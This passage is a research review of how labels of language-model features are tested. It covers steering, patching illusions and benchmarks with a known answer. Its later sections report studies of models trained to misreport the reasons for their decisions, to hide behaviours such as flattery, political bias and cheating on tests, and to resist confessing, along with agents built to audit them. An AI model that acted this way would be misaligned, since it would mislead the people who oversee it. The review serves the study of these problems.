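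The causal test used groups of neurons with labels about the same concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations. For each concept, Huang and colleagues chose tasks that depend on it, such as converting miles to kilometres or putting a verb into the past tense. They ranked the neurons in a layer, patched in the top-ranked ones from a different prompt, and counted how often the answer switched as expected. They compared three rankings:

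- a random order
- the score of GPT-4's label for the concept
- how strongly each neuron's activity separated the concept's tokens from other tokens in the test inputs

On most tasks, ranking neurons by label did about as well as ordering them randomly. Ranking them by labels about numbers did better than random but much worse than ranking them by activity. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in the activity ranking accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

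The activity ranking is also a correlation, so correlations can find neurons that matter. Reducing a neuron's activations to a short written label lost most of the useful information. The comparison somewhat favours the activity ranking, because the ranking used tokens from the test itself, whereas GPT-4 wrote its labels from general text.

Huang and colleagues also found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the model's answer. Even an accurate label for one neuron would have failed a causal test of that neuron alone. Researchers therefore have a reason to repeat the test on SAE features, which may be better units of analysis than neurons.

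### Descriptions that include the effect on output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, made this comparison on about 12,000 SAE features and neurons from four models. They gave the explainer one of three kinds of evidence about each feature:

- **Activating text.** The explainer reads the passages on which the feature is most active, as in the standard pipeline.
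- **Vocabulary projection.** A model has a matrix that turns its final activations into a score for every possible next token. Multiplying a feature's direction by this matrix gives a list of the tokens that the feature should promote or suppress.
- **Token change.** The researchers amplify the feature on 32 short random prompts and record which tokens' scores change most.

Only the last method intervenes on the model. Vocabulary projection takes a single matrix multiplication and estimates the effect from the weights.

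The researchers then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, another model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers generated text with the feature amplified, then did the same for two randomly chosen features. A judge model had to pick which of the three sets of texts fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

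Descriptions generated from activating text usually did better on the input test, and descriptions from either output method did better on the output test, sometimes by as much as 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three kinds of evidence beat each single method on both tests in nearly every case. The exception was an existing set of neuron labels, each chosen from several candidates for having the best simulation score. Those labels did best on the input test, which resembles the simulation score.

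The output scores were still modest. The best descriptions reached about 66% for features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and 45% to 50% for features in the MLP layers, which contain the neurons. If the judge recognised the right texts in a share $k$ of cases and guessed among the three sets in the rest, its success rate would be $k + (1-k)/3$. A rate of 66% would then mean that it recognised the right texts in about half of cases, and a rate of 45% to 50% that it did so in 18% to 25%. The test is also fairly easy, since even a vague description can fit the right set of texts better than two sets produced by unrelated features.

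Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 100 features whose input and output descriptions had each passed both tests, and compared the two descriptions by hand. They were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects of the feature and were more complete together. For another 23, the output description named a broader concept, and for 13, the two had no clear relation. So even when both descriptions are successful, what activates a feature often only partly explains what it does.

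### Steering against simple baselines

If a label correctly names what a feature promotes, amplifying the feature should make the model write about that concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this for 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from automated labels on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE features.

In *AxBench*, a judge model gives each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept scores 0. *AxBench* also measures how well a method detects a concept, as the probability that it scores a text containing the concept higher than a text without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

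| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
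| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAE features chosen by their labels did poorly at both detection and steering. A classifier that only counted words detected concepts better, scoring 0.914. More important for causal claims, a direction that reliably indicates a concept can be almost useless for producing it. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer. Using labelled examples to choose a different SAE feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

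A low steering score can result from a problem with the feature or with its label, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. If the label is wrong, the benchmark tests the feature on a concept it doesn't represent. Wu, Arora and colleagues partly blame the labels, which tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

Later work supports that explanation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature two scores, both based on the tokens that the feature's direction should promote. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match the text the model generates with the feature amplified. Features with high output scores steered the model much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

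Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automated labels with tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For each feature and post, they computed the share of tokens on which the feature fired, then matched features to the tags they predicted best. They filtered out rare tags, as well as features with a low output score, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but overall they still steered less well than prompting.

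When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the filter on output scores, performance fell only modestly. The features were then selected by correlation alone, and they were surprised by how well the labels predicted the features' effects. But these were the 50 strongest matches from dictionaries of about 131,000 features. Their success shows that some features have causally accurate labels, but it is weak evidence about a typical feature. The tags were also simpler than the concepts in *AxBench*, and their simplicity improved the results of prompting too. However, SAE features nearly caught up with prompting on the score for including the concept, so simpler tags do not explain the whole improvement.

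Selecting features by correlation does not reliably find the best ones for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the features with the highest statistical scores was suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods. SAEs often split one concept between several features, and features close to the direction of a trained probe tended to steer about equally well. Keeping only the top-ranked few can therefore miss others that would work.

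Steering also tests only one kind of causal claim. Amplifying the full-stop neuron from OpenAI's example might make the model capitalise the next word, but it would not make the model write about full stops, even though the label "full stops" correctly describes the neuron's input. When steering fails, it shows that the label is a poor guide to controlling the model, but it doesn't show what the feature normally does.

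Even when an experiment succeeds, whether the result reveals anything about the model's ordinary behaviour depends on the intervention. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" because it forces a feature to a high value at every token.

### What ablation can miss

The effect of ablating a component depends on the reference value, so whether the component counts as necessary for a task does too. Suppose a component has an activation $a$ of 6 on every year prompt and an average activation of 2 over general web text. If the score on the task is $M = 1 + 0.5a$, the score on year prompts is 4.0.

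| Replacement | New activation | Score left | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Average over web text | 2 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Average over the year prompts | 6 | 4.0 | 0 |

All three results are correct. They are consistent with the claim that the component signals that the prompt contains a year, but the last one contradicts the claim that the component encodes which year it is.

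Redundancy can hide a component whichever replacement a researcher chooses. If components A and B can each produce the behaviour alone, A's necessity is 0 but its sufficiency is 1. Measuring both scores separates four simple arrangements:

| Arrangement | Necessity of A | Sufficiency of A |
|---|---|---|
| Only A produces the behaviour | 1 | 1 |
| Either A or B can produce it | 0 | 1 |
| A and B must work together | 1 | 0 |
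| A plays no part | 0 | 0 |

Values for real components are rarely this clean. The self-repair described earlier is also harder to detect than in this table, because a backup such as B may be inactive until the main component fails. B would then appear unimportant in an ordinary run, and a search based on activity would miss it. When A has low necessity but high sufficiency, there is good reason to ablate it together with other candidates.

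A sufficiency test disrupts the model more than removing one component does, because it keeps only the component being tested and replaces nearly everything else. If the behaviour disappears, the component may have needed the rest of the model only for something basic, such as activations of the usual size. A low sufficiency score therefore does not prove that the replaced components contributed anything specific to the task.

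### Patching that creates the effect

Ablation often makes a component look less important than it is. Patching can do the opposite and make a direction appear to carry information that the model never uses it for. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input $x$ to its output:

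$$h_1 = x \qquad h_2 = 0 \qquad h_3 = x \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The information travels through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit $h_2$ could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it stays at 0 for every input. The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on the input 3 and patches in activity from a run on 5.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden units | Output |
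|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, 0, 3 | 3 |
| $h_1$ alone | 5, 0, 3 | 3 |
| $h_2$ alone | 3, 0, 3 | 3 |
| $h_3$ alone | 3, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 4, 1, 3 | 5 |

The last patch looks exactly as successful as the patch of $h_3$, even though the network normally uses neither of the units it changes. Along the combined direction, the two runs differ only because the disconnected unit $h_1$ differs by 2. Patching splits that difference equally between $h_1$ and the dormant unit $h_2$, which moves $h_2$ from 0 to 1 and adds 2 to the output.

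The same thing can happen in a language model. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small chooses which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Earlier work had found that certain attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS, the automated search described earlier, to look for a direction in that MLP that seemed to carry the position. They measured the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that each patch removed.

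| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| The direction that DAS found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction that DAS found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

An effect of 46.7% is large enough to matter. The model normally favours the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average, and removing 46.7% of that preference (measured in log-odds) would reduce the ratio to about 6 to 1. A few components with effects of this size could together switch the answer.

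Two comparisons suggest that the effect of patching along the direction that DAS found is an illusion. Patching the whole layer did not weaken the model's preference, even though it also replaces the activity along that direction. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the effect, but that part should be irrelevant if the direction really carries the information.

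Another possible explanation is that the layer might contain two real signals about position that normally cancel out, and patching one direction separates them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because their argument predicts such a direction in every MLP layer between two communicating components. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the layer's output, and a search for a direction can use the variation in them. Makelov and colleagues regard the direction in the residual stream as genuine because further experiments connected it to the attention heads that choose the name.

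The same mechanism may explain why researchers can change a fact in a model by editing a layer that does not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work through a dormant pathway, so changing the model's answer is weak evidence of where it stored the original fact.

Anyone who finds a direction in an MLP layer by optimisation can run two comparisons with little compute. The result needs another explanation if intervening on the direction has a large effect but intervening on the whole layer has none, or if the effect depends on the part of the direction that is disconnected from the layer's output.

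### Activations outside their normal range

In the three-unit network, patching gave $h_2$ a value that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this problem arises easily, even when every patched value comes from a real run. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the edge. Taking the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues prove that, with enough swaps, this will happen for any shape except a box aligned with the neurons.

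They also tested three common methods on real models: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping directions found by DAS. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution. Some published experiments make much larger changes, multiplying a feature's value by as much as 15.

Pushing activations outside their normal range is harmless if later layers don't respond to the change, because it then cannot affect the output. Whether it matters also depends on the claim being tested. A small displacement might not affect the conclusion that a layer represents a concept, but it could invalidate a detailed account of how the next layer uses that concept.

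Grant and colleagues construct an example in which the output changes as expected for the wrong reason. A small network classifies an activation as A if its units produce a positive total, and as B otherwise. One unit outputs $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. This unit outputs 0 for all four.

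A researcher subtracts the average for B from the average for A, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds the result to (0, 0, 1, 0). The new activation is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, and the network answers A. The entire effect comes from this unit, which plays no part in recognising a real A, even though the experiment seems to confirm that the added direction turns B into A.

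An intervention can also cause a change that the researcher misses. In an extended version of this network, the output also depends on a value from the context. Natural inputs give a third answer, C, only when that value is at least 1, but after the intervention, any value above 0.75 gives C. A researcher who tested only low values would conclude that the intervention only turned B into A.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the DAS search for a direction, favouring swaps that land near the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In experiments with artificial data, a version of the penalty reduced the distance between natural and swapped activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% with or without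 it. The directions found with the penalty also worked better on groups of classes left out of the search.

Keeping activations closer to their normal range reduces the risk but does not remove it, since a hidden pathway could become active just outside that range. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful changes from harmless ones. They recommend that researchers report how far an intervention moves the activations and repeat the intervention in different contexts.

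In their steering experiments, Jørgensen and Hansen set features to values from 100 to 575 and kept whichever value produced the best text. This is a reasonable way to find out what a feature can make a model write, but evidence about what it does in ordinary use would have to come from changes within the feature's normal range.

### How cleanly an intervention changes one property

Even an intervention within the normal range may change too little or too much. Suppose a researcher wants to change whether a model represents a subject as singular or plural. If some trace of the original number remains, a later layer may recover it, and the experiment will understate the importance of grammatical number. If the intervention also changes the tense, the researcher may attribute an effect of tense to number.

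Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both faults. Causal probing is the practice of changing a model's representation of a property and observing the output. They define completeness, $C$, as how thoroughly the intervention transforms the target property, and selectivity, $Q$, as how little it affects other properties. They combine the two by harmonic mean and call the result reliability:

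$$\text{Reliability} = \frac{2CQ}{C+Q}$$

An intervention with completeness of 0.9 and selectivity of 0.3 scores 0.45, while one with 0.6 on both measures scores 0.6. An ordinary average would give 0.6 in both cases and hide the first intervention's damage to other properties.

This "reliability" is separate from agreement across runs, since an intervention could score a poor 0.45 every time. Selectivity concerns other properties inside the model, unlike the specificity score at the start of this section, which concerns the effect on other behaviours.

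All the methods that Canby and colleagues compared involved a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity. More complete and more reliable interventions affected the model's behaviour more. A small effect may therefore mean either that the model makes little use of a property or that the intervention did not fully change it. Researchers need to measure completeness before concluding that a property is unimportant.

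Canby and colleagues also found that non-linear interventions were almost always more reliable than linear ones. The study's 2024 preprint reported a more mixed result, in which non-linear methods did better in early and middle layers and linear methods did better in later ones.

The published result does not settle the dispute over non-linear maps described earlier. Even if a non-linear method is better at changing one property without affecting others, the model may not use that property in its computation the way a researcher has proposed.

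### Proposing and testing explanations

Correlation is usually the practical starting point because it takes far less compute than intervention. Running a model once on each of a thousand prompts records the activity of every feature, while ablating a million features one at a time on the same prompts would take a billion runs. Researchers can use correlations to choose a short list of features and intervene only on those. Huang and colleagues' activity ranking and Jørgensen and Hansen's matched tags both suggest that a good correlation can find components with real effects.

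A short list made this way will leave out anything that the chosen texts do not activate. In some SAEs for Gemma-2, up to 29% of features are "dead": no text in the dataset activates them, so the standard pipeline has nothing to label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts for a sample of these features, using the tokens that each feature should promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled features in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one token, so it is unclear how often these features matter in ordinary use. Even so, researchers can use evidence about output to find candidates that activating text misses.

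Amplifying a feature shows what it can promote but not when the model normally activates it. One feature that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. An explainer given only the activating text would label it "business competition", and one given only the output would label it "war". Given both, an explainer can infer that the feature promotes ideas such as trade wars and bidding wars. To learn whether the model needs the feature to produce those ideas, a researcher would still have to ablate it and check whether another feature takes over.

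## Tests where the right answer is known

Researchers can't check the results of intervention experiments on ordinary models against the true mechanism, because nobody knows it. They can avoid this problem by building a known rule into a network themselves. Any explanation that gives a different rule is then wrong, and the share of wrong explanations is an error rate, which repeated runs can't provide.

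### Functions and circuits built by hand

The simplest targets are synthetic functions rather than networks. FIND, a benchmark from 2023, gives an interpretability agent a function that stands in for a network component and tests whether the agent can describe it correctly. If the function returned a high value for every year except 1999, for example, an agent that stopped experimenting once it had thought of "years" would miss the exception. Because a function has no internal parts, this kind of test covers experimenting and describing but not the harder job of finding the right component.

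Tracr, also from 2023, is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The researcher knows what every part does, though compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. InterpBench (2024) gets closer to ordinary networks by training a model until it contains a chosen circuit.

Scoring a method is simple when the circuit is known. Suppose the circuit has 10 connections, and a method returns 8 connections, of which 6 are right. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60. If the method instead gives every connection in the network an importance score, researchers can use the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it, and it is 0.5 if the scores are random.

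### One benchmark for many methods

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), combines one network of this kind with four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks include choosing the correct name from two, adding and subtracting, and answering multiple-choice questions. Researchers develop their methods on public data, and the benchmark scores those methods on a private test set.

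The first track covers circuits. Nobody knows the true circuits in the four ordinary models, so Mueller and colleagues measure how much of the behaviour a circuit recovers:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to a contrasting prompt, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. If the preference is 6 in the full model, 0 in the ablated one and 4.5 in the circuit, then $f$ is 0.75. If the circuit leaves out components that lower the preference, its preference could reach 9, which would make $f$ 1.5.

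Whether 1.5 is better than 1 depends on the purpose. Someone looking for the parts that help the model do well would prefer 1.5. Someone explaining what the model actually does would want exactly 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two metrics, each covering circuits that keep from 0.1% to 100% of the connections:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

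The circuit performance ratio (CPR) should be high, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) should be close to 0. Both depend mostly on large circuits. If circuits with up to half the connections recover nothing, and recovery then rises steadily to 1, CMD is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, about what random circuits scored. If circuits with up to 2% of the connections recovered nothing but those with 5% or more were perfect, the method would have a CMD of about 0.035. An excellent CMD is therefore weak evidence that a method works for circuits small enough for a person to understand.

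EAP-IG, the patching estimate described earlier, did best on average. On the names task in GPT-2, it had a CMD of 0.03. Information flow routes, which selects connections by the similarity of activations without intervening, had a CMD of 0.42. This method usually beat random selection, but not always. Circuits made of whole components also did poorly, since including a component means including all its outgoing connections.

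The second track tests whether a method can find a variable from a proposed algorithm. For addition, the variable is the carried 1, which occurs in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. If a method has located the carry, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

DAS, the automated search for directions, usually did best, but it also had the biggest advantage because it uses the proposed algorithm to construct its directions. SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons as a starting point. For the variable that holds the answer to a multiple-choice question in Llama-3.1, DAS averaged 94% accuracy across layers, selected neurons 86%, and selected SAE features 80%. Swapping the entire activation, with no selection, gave 77%.

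No method convincingly found the carry variable. Results for Gemma-2 were at chance, and the best average for Llama-3.1 was 54%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no such variable or may represent it non-linearly. Because the right answer is unknown, we can't tell whether the methods failed or the hypothesis about the models was wrong. Testing the methods on a network built to carry the 1 could separate these two explanations.

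Three teams later entered eight methods in the circuit track of a public competition that used the benchmark (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team averaged the scores of several existing methods and raised CPR for GPT-2's names task to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team resampled the prompts and discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples. This filter gave some of the best CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 its CMD was 0.45, far worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won.

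In the second track, the only team to enter added non-linear steps to DAS. Average accuracy at isolating a city's country in Llama-3.1 rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible method may have learned the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, a problem Sutter and colleagues demonstrated with untrained networks. They ask for more controls before anyone treats the higher score as evidence of better localisation.

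### Rules that a model may misreport

A benchmark can also test whether access to a model's internals helps. If a model truthfully explains its own rule when asked, an auditor with an interpretability tool may succeed only because they also asked the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and they built 720 models to remove it.

Each is a version of Gemma-2-2B that they fine-tuned to answer yes or no according to a hidden decision tree. Every input has ten named fields, such as a car's price, colour and horsepower. The tree depends on one to four of them, which is its depth. One illustrative rule for flagging policy violations depends on the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and the estimated risk. Zhong and colleagues trained 20 models for each combination of four depths, three scenarios and three kinds of self-explanation:

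- In the faithful group, the model gives the real reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off".
- In the second group, training included no explanations, so the model produces little or nothing useful when asked.
- In the misleading group, the model answers by the real rule but confidently cites fields that play no part in it.

An agent sees ten inputs with the model's answers, and usually the output of one tool on those inputs. GPT-5.1 proposes a rule from this evidence, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to the other 90 inputs. The table shows the percentage of answers predicted correctly. The last column gives the agent's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for identifying the relevant fields in the group with no explanations.

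| Evidence besides the ten answers | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading | Fields found (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| SAE features with labels | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
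| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

A gradient measures how much a small change in a field would change the model's preference for "yes". RelP, a related method, scores each field's influence. The logit lens converts activations from intermediate layers into the words they would predict.

When the model explained itself faithfully, asking it worked at least as well as using any tool. When its explanation was missing or misleading, RelP and gradients added roughly three to five points over the ten answers alone. The other tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues describe them as within about one point of the no-tool baseline, but circuit tracing was 1.7 points below it in the first column and 2.3 below in the second.

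RelP's advantage was largest when evidence was scarce. With only three labelled inputs, it added about ten points where explanations were missing or misleading. On the deepest trees it was only slightly more accurate, but it still identified many more of the relevant fields, with an F1 of 56.7 compared with 34.0.

The design of the test partly explains this gap. A tree of depth 4 has 16 endpoints, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them. If all endpoints are equally common, about 52% of new inputs will lead to an endpoint that no example reached. An agent that knew every field and threshold, but had to guess the answer at those endpoints, would score about 74%. RelP's agent scored 60.8%. Accuracy at this depth is therefore a poor measure of how much a tool reveals, and the F1 score is more informative.

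A simple program's result also qualifies the case for internal access. The program finds decision trees that fit the ten answers and combines their predictions for new inputs by vote. Without access to the model's internals, it scored 78.5% in the misleading group, almost the same as RelP's 78.7%. The program does have an advantage, because it is built to look for decision trees and the rule is one. That advantage helped less in the other two groups, where the program scored 77.1% with no explanations and 76.3% with faithful ones. In those groups, its gain over the ten answers alone was only about half of RelP's.

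To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues analysed each tool's scores for the car models' five two-valued fields. After accounting for which field it was and its value, whether the field belonged to the rule explained a further 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but only about 2% or less for SAE features and the logit lens. The logit lens scores mostly reflected which field it was. An SAE feature labelled "colour" can correctly indicate that the prompt mentions a colour, but every prompt in the car scenario does. The agent needs to know whether changing the colour would change the answer, which is what gradients estimate.

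The study also derives a limit on what any tool can add. Let $Y$ be the model's answer on a new input $X$, $D$ the labelled examples, $V$ the model's explanation and $W$ the tool's output. The greatest possible gain in accuracy satisfies

$$0 \le \text{gain} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

where $I$ is the information that the tool gives about the answer beyond everything else the agent has. If the model's explanation already reveals the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. If $I$ is 0.005 nats, a unit of information, the gain can't exceed five percentage points. The formula gives only a ceiling, so a large $I$ does not guarantee that an agent will make use of the information.

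Zhong and colleagues then automated the search for a better agent. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, tried 78 variants in about 25.5 hours for roughly $600. It developed the variants on car models with no explanations, and the researchers tested improvements elsewhere.

| Test | RelP accuracy | Final agent's accuracy | RelP F1 | Final agent's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models used for development | 80.7 | 82.7 | 80.1 | 85.0 |
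| Other scenarios | 79.2 | 80.6 | 77.5 | 80.5 |
| Misleading explanations | 78.7 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 |

The gains in accuracy are mostly within the margin of error. The final agent combined RelP with computer-generated candidate rules and more structured checking. The search improved how the agent used a good signal, but Claude Code found no new source of useful information and discarded more than 45 attempts, including ones based on SAE features and attention weights. A known answer makes this kind of search possible because every variant gets an objective score.

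### Models with hidden behaviours

Decision trees over labelled fields are far simpler than the problems that worry auditors. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter the user at every opportunity. Others show their hidden behaviour only in particular contexts, for example by subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

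The models learned these behaviours either from documents describing them or from example conversations. Many then confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to train them not to. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only examples of good concealment. KTO also penalised examples of confession and produced models that were harder to expose.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a second model to write many pieces of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, and it did not need access to the target's internals.

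Five tools used the target model's internals: SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Their average effect depended on how the target had learned and concealed its behaviour.

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success from the five tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
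| Conversations | SFT | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Internal access clearly helped in some cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with an SAE, whose features pointed it towards AI governance, and in 14 with activation oracles. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the tools that only generated prompts. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, none of the internal tools helped. Making the target write the user's side of the conversation worked in 15 of 16 runs for one version of the model and 14 for another, because the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

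The agent also sometimes failed to use the right clue when a tool provided it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and never tested for cheating. Other clues were misleading. When steered towards honesty, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these up. This steering lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between a tool's useful output and the agent's eventual success, and suggest that it may narrow as agents improve.

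*Pando* and *AuditBench* both found that good prompting is hard to beat, and that SAEs and the logit lens add little on most targets. These shared findings do not extend to internal access in general, because none of *AuditBench*'s tools used gradients or RelP, the methods that helped in *Pando*. An agent with RelP might do better on hidden behaviours, but it would first need prompts that trigger them, whereas every prompt in *Pando* uses the hidden rule.

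*AuditBench* also does little to measure false alarms. Every target has a hidden behaviour, and nine wrong guesses do not lower the score if the tenth is right. An auditor who reported ten suspicions about every model could score well but would be little use to a company deciding whether to release a model. To measure false alarms, researchers need targets without hidden behaviours.

### Networks with nothing to find

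A network with random weights is the natural test case because it has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual scores would reveal that lack of learning. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE, and a model graded the labels by fuzzing, the test on marked tokens described earlier.

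In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The gap narrowed as model size increased. Heap and colleagues ran a stricter control, in which each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the scoring method can detect a complete lack of structure.

The contrast suggests that the high scores come from regularities in the input. In an ordinary random network, the word "cat" enters as the same vector each time, and random layers can preserve much of that regularity. An SAE can then find a feature that fires on "cat", and an explainer can label the feature's activity correctly, but the label doesn't describe anything the network has learned.

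To see whether features went beyond single words, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token $t$. A feature that fires only on "cat" has an entropy $H$ of 0, and one whose activity is split equally among four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits.

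| Network | Label score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Random weights | Often similar to the trained network | Usually lower, with no similar rise |
| New random vector for every token | Near chance | High throughout |

Neither entropy nor label quality is enough alone, since pure noise has high entropy and a random network can have excellent labels. Even together, they do not directly measure whether a feature is abstract, because a feature might fire on many tokens for a superficial reason, such as their position in the sentence.

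Heap and colleagues acknowledge the reasonable reply that a random network still performs a simple computation by preserving, and perhaps amplifying, structure in its input, so an SAE that describes this computation is not making a mistake. This reply defends the SAE's description of the activations, but it does not justify inferring learned mechanisms from a high average score. The result also does not show that trained networks lack learned features, or that SAEs cannot find them. Compared with random networks, trained networks had better scores in earlier work on one-layer language models, and SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from them in work on chess games.

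*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a broader argument about this problem. Its title refers to a well-known neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity. They had run thousands of statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. With 100,000 tests and a 5% false-positive rate, about 5,000 would be positive by chance.

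Correcting for multiple tests removed the false positives in the salmon scan, but it would not remove the high scores that Heap and colleagues found, because the labels do predict the activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the difficulty is more fundamental in AI because, for many common questions, more than one explanation fits the record of a network's computation. It proposes treating claims about how a model works as statistical and causal inferences, which would require researchers to state the alternatives to an explanation and what evidence would rule them out.

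One practical step is to compare each trained feature with features from random networks. If $b$ of $N$ random features score at least as well as the trained one, a simple estimate of the chance of seeing such a score without learning is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+N}$$

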